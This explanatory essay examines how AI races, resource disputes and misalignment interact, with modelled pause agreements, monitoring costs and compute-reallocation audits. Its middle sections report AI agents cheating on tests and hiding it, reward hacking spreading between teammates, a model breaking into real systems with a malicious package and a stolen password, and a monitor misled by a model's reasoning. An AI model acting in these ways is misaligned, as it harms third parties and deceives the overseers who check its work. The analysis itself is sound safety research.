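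Iran showed in early 2026 that data centres are vulnerable. It attacked American data centres in the Gulf with drones the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). More than six months later, Amazon's damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. Some customers lost their data permanently, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had deliberately targeted Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain, TechSpot reported in *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

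The data centres were targets in a war fought for reasons other than obtaining chips, and Iran captured none. The attacks may have slowed AI development slightly. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI had planned to take a fifth of a huge new data centre complex in the United Arab Emirates, but by September it still had not signed a lease.

States also keep chips from their rivals without violence. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, mainly to preserve its lead. China has similarly restricted exports of metals, requiring licences for gallium and germanium from 2023 and for seven rare earth elements from April 2025. Other countries have ores containing these metals, and China's advantage lies mostly in refining them. An army that seized a mine would still need a refinery, and a country that wants to be independent of China can build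 one.

In these disputes, scarcity is often a result of rivalry, which reverses the order in Homer-Dixon's account. Even the Emirates, which are on good terms with Washington, spent years lobbying for advanced chips before getting the same access as European countries. Meierding warns that a belief in resource wars can make them more likely. A government that expects others to seize supplies may hoard them and restrict trade. This antagonises other countries and makes it harder for them to buy what they need, until one of them decides to fight. She is writing about oil, but export controls on chips and minerals could start the same cycle.

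### From hostile states to misaligned AI

Hostility between states could make misalignment more likely even if no war follows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates, adding a second country to the model of a race between AI companies. In its scenario, the leading country is six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes about 11% of the gap each month. If both go at full speed, the estimated chance that either causes a catastrophe is 80%, compared with 75% for one country racing alone.

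A foreign rival limits how far a government can slow its own companies. The common rule that lowers the risk to 6% within one country would let the follower overtake after about 14 months. The slowest steady pace that keeps the leader ahead until it finishes leaves a 72% chance of catastrophe. The best steady pace leaves 57%, including 33 percentage points from the follower's AI. A cap on monthly risk would raise the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the leader would slow down only once its systems were very powerful. The follower would then catch up, with equally powerful systems but less knowledge of safety.

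Secrecy is another link, and it has some historical support. In the missile race of the 1950s, the United States hurried partly because it did not know how few missiles the Soviet Union had. But secrecy about AI research could also make restraint easier. In Gan's scenario, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If half as many of the leader's ideas leaked, the follower would need about 15. A leader that spent all 15 months on safety research could lower the chance of catastrophe to 18%, compared with 29% for a 12-month pause without the extra secrecy. This benefit depends on the leader pausing, though, and a government that hides its research out of fear of a rival may prefer to move further ahead.

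A secretive government may also withhold what its researchers learn about safety. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. If the leader pauses for a year of safety research and then finishes, while the follower carries on until it finishes too, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 94% in the model. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the chance falls to 47%. Few other changes in the model help as much. But this result depends on safety methods developed for one country's systems working on another's, and nobody has measured how much useful safety research states keep from each other.

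The evidence is thinnest for pressure to deploy AI in the military. An officer who expects an enemy's system to react within seconds has a reason to stop requiring human approval for each action. Dropping that approval would raise U, the chance that nobody corrects a failure in time. Rendall and colleagues expect states in an AI race to neglect safety, and the Gulf attacks show that a government at war will strike data centres. But the attacks do not show that any government responded by loosening its control over AI.

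### How long two countries could pause

An agreement between the leading countries could weaken all of these pressures if each could check that the other was complying. The AI Futures Project proposes a pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, during which inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

In Gan's model, if the leader pauses alone for a year and keeps up its safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for a year, it falls only slightly more, to 27%. The advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. A leader that pauses alone for more than a year loses its lead, whereas a joint pause lowers the risk to 7% if it lasts two years and to 2.3% if it lasts three.

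These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for instance by using its AI to stop the other's. If the second country continues until it also finishes, the risk is 79% after a two-year joint pause, compared with 99% for a race. Much of the pause's benefit therefore depends on whether the second country is stopped after the first finishes.

Each country would still be tempted to cheat. Gan gives the outcomes invented values:

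- 2.5 for each country if both pause
- 1.0 for each if both race
- 3.2 for a country that advances secretly and gets away with it
- 0.6 for a country that waits while the other advances

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both are back in the race. A country that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if caught and 3.2 if not, compared with 2.5 for complying. On average, cheating is no better than complying once the chance of being caught reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

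Inspectors must find the cheating before it succeeds. If they have w months, and their monitoring would detect cheating an average of m times a month, the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × m for each country. Neither will accept a cost above 1.5, which is how much more it gains from pausing together than from racing, so the agreement works only if w is at least 0.383 × 27 ÷ 1.5, or 6.9 months.

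That time shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement, because they keep acquiring chips. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause has more compute for its secret programme and reaches the leader's level sooner:

| Months since the pause began | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country | Worth more than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
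| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, well short of the five years in the AI Futures Project's plan. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts at least 31.8 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. Promising to do equal amounts of safety research, and letting inspectors check it, would make cooperation more valuable and extend the agreement to 25.5 months.

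A chip shortage could make a pause easier to sustain, even if it does little to slow a race. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. If compute stopped growing, the time available to catch cheating would stop shrinking.

Export controls could help or hinder an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring. Controls that limit the follower's supply of chips give the leader more time to respond. But Gan does not account for the resentment they cause, and a government that sees the controls as an attempt to keep it weak may refuse an agreement that would hold it in second place.

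The monitoring in the example is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but it would miss 68% of attempts. A government that cheated because it misjudged the odds would therefore probably succeed. The threat to restart the race must also be believable. Gan's invented values assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If governments believed the chance was 80%, as in the scenario, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause would make the threat believable after about six months, but the agreement would stop being worth keeping after about ten, so it would work for only about four months.

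The example also includes the price of inspections but not the risk from what inspectors might reveal. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An attacker could use a list of AI data centres prepared for inspectors to choose targets. After the Iranian strikes, the Emirates began considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would be safer from drones but harder for another country's satellites to find and count.

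## Whether removing one danger would remove the other

An agreement that ended the AI race would not give engineers a method for building an AI that does what they intend. Such a method would leave states and companies with the same disputes as before. Two thought experiments describe extreme versions of these cases. In the first, a single developer has all the energy and chips it wants, and nobody is trying to catch up. In the second, every AI does what its owner wants, and the owners keep competing.

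### One developer and no rival

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have made the best-known case that a developer with no competitors would still fail to align its AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out their book's argument. Developers start with billions of random numbers instead of designing a modern AI part by part. An automatic process then adjusts each number slightly, over and over, until the system gives good answers. This process rewards good behaviour, but a system can behave well for reasons its developers never intended.

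Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but their descendants inherited a taste for sweetness rather than a desire for energy itself, and they now satisfy that taste with sucralose, which contains no energy. Similarly, an AI that learned to win people's approval might find, once it had more power than in training, that drugging people was the easiest way to get it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to pursue its goals persistently and take whatever resources would help.

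They also think companies are racing recklessly, but their argument would still apply without a race, because a developer with a century to spare would still be growing an AI it didn't understand.

On the other hand, it could spend that century making each system only slightly more capable than the last, studying each one for years and abandoning any training method that had unexpected bad results. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes the danger seriously but calls the book's central argument much weaker than its authors claim, and rejects Yudkowsky's confidence of more than 98%.

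Much of this disagreement is about the step from an AI too weak to overpower people to one that could. Nobody can fully test that step in advance, because a weaker system may behave well only while bad behaviour would fail. If the step is small, what developers learned from the last safe system will probably still apply. Developers can keep the step small if they have time, but they may have to take a larger one if they are rushed.

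In Gan's race model, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, and a lone developer would have much the same reason to go slowly. But Gan assumes that safety research works.

How much ending the race would help depends heavily on this assumption, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose racing developers have a 40% chance of building a misaligned system. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance that patience would cut this to 5%, and a 30% chance that the problem is too hard for patience to help. The lone developer's chance of building a misaligned system is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%, so ending the race removes more than half of the danger. If the chance that patience works is only 20%, the lone developer's risk is 33%, and ending the race removes less than a fifth of the danger.

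A monopoly might also be careless, because it would have no competitor whose results could expose its mistakes, and perhaps nobody outside it would have the chips to check its work. Choosing a conscientious company as the monopoly wouldn't be enough either. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that whether careful developers arrive first matters only if somebody knows how to align an AI, and that nobody does yet.

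### What misbehaving models say about racing

Tests of current systems suggest that the lone developer's job would be hard. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that five leading models had all cheated on hacking exercises it gave them, and that most did not disclose it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents working in teams that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they could see what their teammates had done. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. The agents were collaborators, so rivalry between them wasn't the reason. However, the companies that built them were racing each other, and hurried training could have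 taught the agents to cheat.

The rate of cheating varies widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

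| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four developers are in the same race, so the race alone can't explain why one model cheats almost eighty times as often as another. Even among Google's own models, the rates range from 8% to 63%. OpenAI's result suggests that a company can compete hard and still get rid of most cheating of this kind. But all of these models come from companies with rivals, so nobody knows what the rates would be without a race.

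A good result on one test may not carry over to another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier model in OpenAI's series attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

Anthropic's record gives more detail about causes. In September 2026 the company published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a contractor's mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary.

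Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. This was true, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave in the real world.

Anthropic found no single cause, but it now regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two, one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Staff found the version without this practice much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

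Later experiments suggested that the practice would have helped. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1. A version trained on more of these tasks from the same halfway point averaged about 2.8.

A lone developer might have made the same choice. Anthropic mentions usability and doubts about the quality of the tasks, but no deadline or competitor. A monopoly also wants customers to like its product, although it risks less by annoying them. It would certainly have time to run the later experiments before the release. The episode therefore supports the case for patience, but extra time helps only if somebody thinks of the right experiment. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation.

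Taking more time might not help if the tools for checking models are unreliable. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI that reviews records of other models' actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of them.

### Obedient AI and quarrelling owners

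In the second thought experiment, the chance that a dangerous system is misaligned (M) is zero, so misalignment cannot cause a catastrophe. Any remaining danger comes from what the owners want.

War would remain possible even if researchers solved alignment, and reliable AI could make it more tempting. Suppose a government values military dominance at 100 and thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI it is racing to build would work as intended, so winning the race is worth 60. If researchers then solve alignment, winning is worth 100, and losing is also worse because the rival's AI will work too. Each side then has more reason to hurry or to sabotage the other. Replacing soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fight, with obedient weapons would also remove a check on aggression.

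People often reply that good advice would prevent such wars. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war is wasteful, some bargain should exist that both sides prefer to fighting, but that they may miss it because they disagree about who would win. Suppose two countries claim a gas field worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. A country with a chance p of winning expects 100p − 20 from fighting. If each thinks it has an 80% chance, each demands at least 60, and no division of the field satisfies both. If their AI advisers persuade them that the odds are even, each will settle for anything above 30, which leaves 40 to bargain over.

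I find this convincing for wars that start from a miscalculation. I find it less convincing when the problem is trust, as in the model of resource wars, where the buyer can't promise not to invade later. An obedient adviser may even make trust harder to establish, because it will bluff if its owner wants it to, so the other side has no reason to believe what it says. The two sides would still need inspections, or a third party that could punish cheating.

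### Fish in a shared lake

Obedient AI could also exhaust a resource that nobody owns. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with language models that fished a simulated lake, grazed a common pasture or polluted a shared river. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month five agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish double by the next month, up to that limit.

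If each agent takes 10 tonnes of fish a month, 50 tonnes remain and grow back to 100, so each agent can catch 120 tonnes a year indefinitely. If each takes 15 tonnes in the first month, only 25 remain, which grow to 50. The agents can then take 10 tonnes each in the second month, which empties the lake and leaves each with 25 tonnes for the year instead of 120.

An agent that expects the others to hold back should hold back too, but if it expects the other four to take 20 tonnes each, it does best to take the last 20. Alignment with an owner doesn't determine which happens, since the better choice for the owner depends on what the agent expects the others to do.

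All but the most capable models failed to sustain the resources, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Many failed because they didn't work out how their catch would affect the others later. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. These were models from 2024 or earlier, and today's would probably work out the effects of their catch correctly. That would prevent accidental overfishing, but it would not stop an owner who planned to sell the boat next month from overfishing deliberately.

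The experiment therefore gives some hope that AI advisers could help people share a commons, if they can communicate and their owners care about the future. But the lake was far simpler than the atmosphere. Every agent faced the same growth rule, and none had a long history of lobbying against limits.

### Why an AI might want resources

An AI might also compete for resources itself. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any task, so a capable system may seek them whatever its final goal is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved versions of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a simple case, an AI chooses between two doors. One leads to a single outcome and the other to a choice of three. If the AI's ranking of the four outcomes is random, its favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. If the second door led to 99 outcomes,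 the AI would choose it 99% of the time.

But developers train systems for particular purposes rather than picking goals at random, and a system with a modest goal or strict limits might stop once it had enough. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore hold that whether an AI seeks resources depends on the system and its constraints, even though resources can be useful to an AI that does not value them for their own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these constraints to fail. They compare humanity's position to that of orangutans, whose forests people clear without wishing the animals harm.

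A misaligned AI's pursuit of resources differs from competition among humans because peace and abundant resources would do little to stop it. If every country agreed on how to share the world's energy, the agreement would not bind the AI. If power stations doubled their output, an AI with an unlimited goal could use the extra electricity too. Misalignment would cause the resulting conflict, even though it would look like a struggle over resources.

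A minor version of the problem already occurs when an AI agent spends its owner's chips on passing a test instead of doing the job. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an agent that values both its owner's profit and a score the owner doesn't care about. It diverts compute until the last unit is worth as much to it either way:

m × v = ψ / (b<sub>0</sub> + b)

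Here b is the compute the agent diverts, v is the profit from one more unit of useful compute, ψ measures how much the agent values the score, and b<sub>0</sub> is a constant. The share of profit that owners expect to keep, m, falls when a general disaster becomes more likely.

With ψ = 20, b<sub>0</sub> = 1, v = 4 and m = 1, the agent diverts 4 units. If compute becomes so plentiful that v falls to 2, it diverts 9. In this model, scarcity limits diversion because wasting a chip is a greater loss when useful chips are rare. The lone developer with unlimited energy would lose that protection. The danger of a disaster increases diversion. If there is a 50% chance of losing half of all income, m falls to 0.75, and with v back at 4 the agent diverts 5.7 units.

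Pinter asked several AI models to suggest realistic parameter values, and their central estimates implied little diversion, but this is weak evidence. Pinter's model is more useful as a warning that markets discipline an agent only to the extent that it cares about profit.

### When people can't afford the land

AI could also take resources from people legally, by outbidding them. Suppose an hour of AI work costs 50 cents in chips and electricity and can replace an hour of a person's work. No employer will pay the person more than 50 cents an hour for that job. People might still find work, but their wages might not buy enough food.

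The price of food may rise at the same time. If a field grows crops worth $2,000 a year, and a company could earn $20,000 a year by covering it with solar panels for a data centre, the company could offer ten times the rent a farmer could afford. The landowner would become rich, but a tenant with no land or shares could go hungry even while the economy grew quickly.

This could happen even if the AI were aligned. If the data centre's AI earns money for human shareholders, some people are outbidding others, and AI has made the gap between them far larger. A tax that shared the income could prevent hunger without changing any AI system. If the AI instead kept its earnings and bought land for its own purposes, no human owner would gain, and only a government that still had power over the AI could tax it.

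Abundant energy would help in the first case by lowering the price of power and so leaving more land for farms. But it would also make AI labour cheaper, which would push wages down further. Whether people ended up better off would depend mainly on what they owned.

### Losing influence without a disaster

People could lose control over their future while they still had plenty to eat. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes one way this could happen. Companies automate their management one after another because automated firms are faster. The firms increasingly trade with each other, and people can no longer follow or stop what they do. Eventually, industry uses up land, water and air that humans need but machines don't. This happens without any single system rebelling, because each does the job its company gave it.

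Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary people have influence, even where they have few formal rights, because companies need workers and customers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and fights the wars, they argue, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's influence in others. A company that no longer employs many people might lobby for laws that suit its AI systems, and voters whose labour nobody needs would have less power to resist.

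Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation alone doesn't prove that such a loss is permanent. People may still be able to replace the systems, overrule them or change the institutions that use them. But they could also lose those abilities gradually, without any accident to warn them.

Aligned advisers might prevent this by warning their owners where events were heading, but each owner could believe the warning and still delegate decisions to machines. A company whose managers take two days to approve a decision that its rivals' machines make in a minute may go bankrupt before its caution benefits anybody. Advisers could help companies agree on a common rule, but somebody would have to enforce it against firms that would gain by abandoning it.

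Ending competition would weaken the pressure to delegate to AI but not remove it, because people also delegate for convenience. A single world government with obedient AI would have no rivals, but it would need its citizens less than any past government did. Whether citizens kept their influence would depend on the few people who gave the AI its orders.

### Moving compute out of capability research

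Real remedies do less than either thought experiment assumes, but they can also reduce one danger without reducing the other. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project proposed a plan meant to slow AI research without switching off any chips. AI companies would regularly publish how they use their compute, independent auditors would check the figures, and the companies would then move compute from capability research to serving customers and safety work.

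The first stage works like a financial audit. A company logs every job on its chips, sorts the jobs by purpose and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Any work that makes AI more capable counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Larsen and Dean illustrate the second stage with these shares, which don't quite add up to 100%:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
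| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by roughly a year. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to arrange something that lasts longer.

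The delay may be shorter than that. According to Gan's equations, cutting the research share from 50% to 15% moves the finish from 18 months to about 25, a delay of about seven months. If the 18 months describe a lab that starts at 64%, the delay is about nine months. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so after 13 months, 15% of a company's compute is as much as 64% was at the start. Raising the safety share from 4% to 11% would also make safety knowledge grow about 31% faster.

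Companies might also cheat. In their longer version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen concede that the basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to hide or relabel research. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

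Other ways of slowing research would need the same audits. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can break almost any limit on research by using unmonitored chips. One alternative, a deployment lag, would make companies do their research with AI models that are several months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap to be about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag has longer-term benefits.

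Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that people who favour "pacing" AI often haven't said what it would mean or how anyone would enforce it. The audit proposal's main advantage is that it specifies both, though it is offered without much confidence in any particular detail.

Under the plan, the same number of chips would run, so they would use about as much electricity as before. Consumption might even rise, because customers would get more than two and a half times as much compute, and the money they paid for it could buy more chips. The proposal could therefore make misalignment less likely without reducing overshoot.

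Capping the share of compute that companies can use for research at 15% might also make them compete for chips instead of first place, because a company could still get ahead by owning more compute in total. A company that had used 64 of its 100 units of compute for research would need 427 units in total to do as much research as before. Capping the amount of research compute instead of the share would remove that incentive, but it would favour small companies over large ones.

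A country's ability to slow its AI development may depend on keeping its rival short of chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that a slower American frontier would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal. If Parrack is right, the United States would have a reason to keep its export controls while it made AI safer. That would lower misalignment risk but continue a dispute over resources.

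### Fewer data centres or cleaner power

Limits on building data centres, by contrast, directly reduce the use of electricity, land and metals, but they slow AI research only if the leading companies can't find chips elsewhere. Even with a complete freeze on a lab's compute, the chance of catastrophe in the earlier calculation was still 63%. The limits would not do much about overshoot either, since the IEA's central projection is that data centres will use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030.

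In Pinter's model, restricting AI capacity can make AI agents behave better or worse. In an economy with one industry, a small cut shared by all firms can leave people better off, because agents waste less compute when it is scarce. In an example with two industries, software and devices, giving device makers more AI capacity makes software relatively scarce and expensive, so useful work becomes more rewarding for agents in software firms. Limiting the device makers' data centres would make that work less rewarding.

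More clean energy would help most with carbon, which makes up the entire overshoot measured in the footprint accounts. It could also make disputes over fuel less likely. But it would remove one of the constraints on AI developers, and it wouldn't make any system better aligned. The table gives my judgement of the likely effects, including the effects of a reliable alignment method.

| Remedy | Chance of a misalignment catastrophe | Pressure on resources | Rivalry for first place |
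|---|---|---|---|
| Audited cap on capability research | Lower, if safety research uses the time well | Unchanged or higher | Lower in research, perhaps higher over chips |
| Limits on data centres | Slightly lower, unless safety work loses its chips | Slightly lower | Unchanged |
| Abundant clean energy | Slightly higher | Much lower for carbon, mixed for land and metals | Unchanged |
| A reliable method of alignment | Much lower | Unchanged or higher | Possibly higher |

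Some remedies work better together, such as building power stations and capping the share of compute that AI companies use for capability research. If a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, then 64 of every 100 megawatts that a new wind farm supplies to its chips will speed up that research. Under a 15% cap, at most 15 megawatts will, and the rest will mostly serve customers and safety researchers. A government that wants both cheap electricity and safer AI would therefore do well to have audits of the cap working before the new power stations open.
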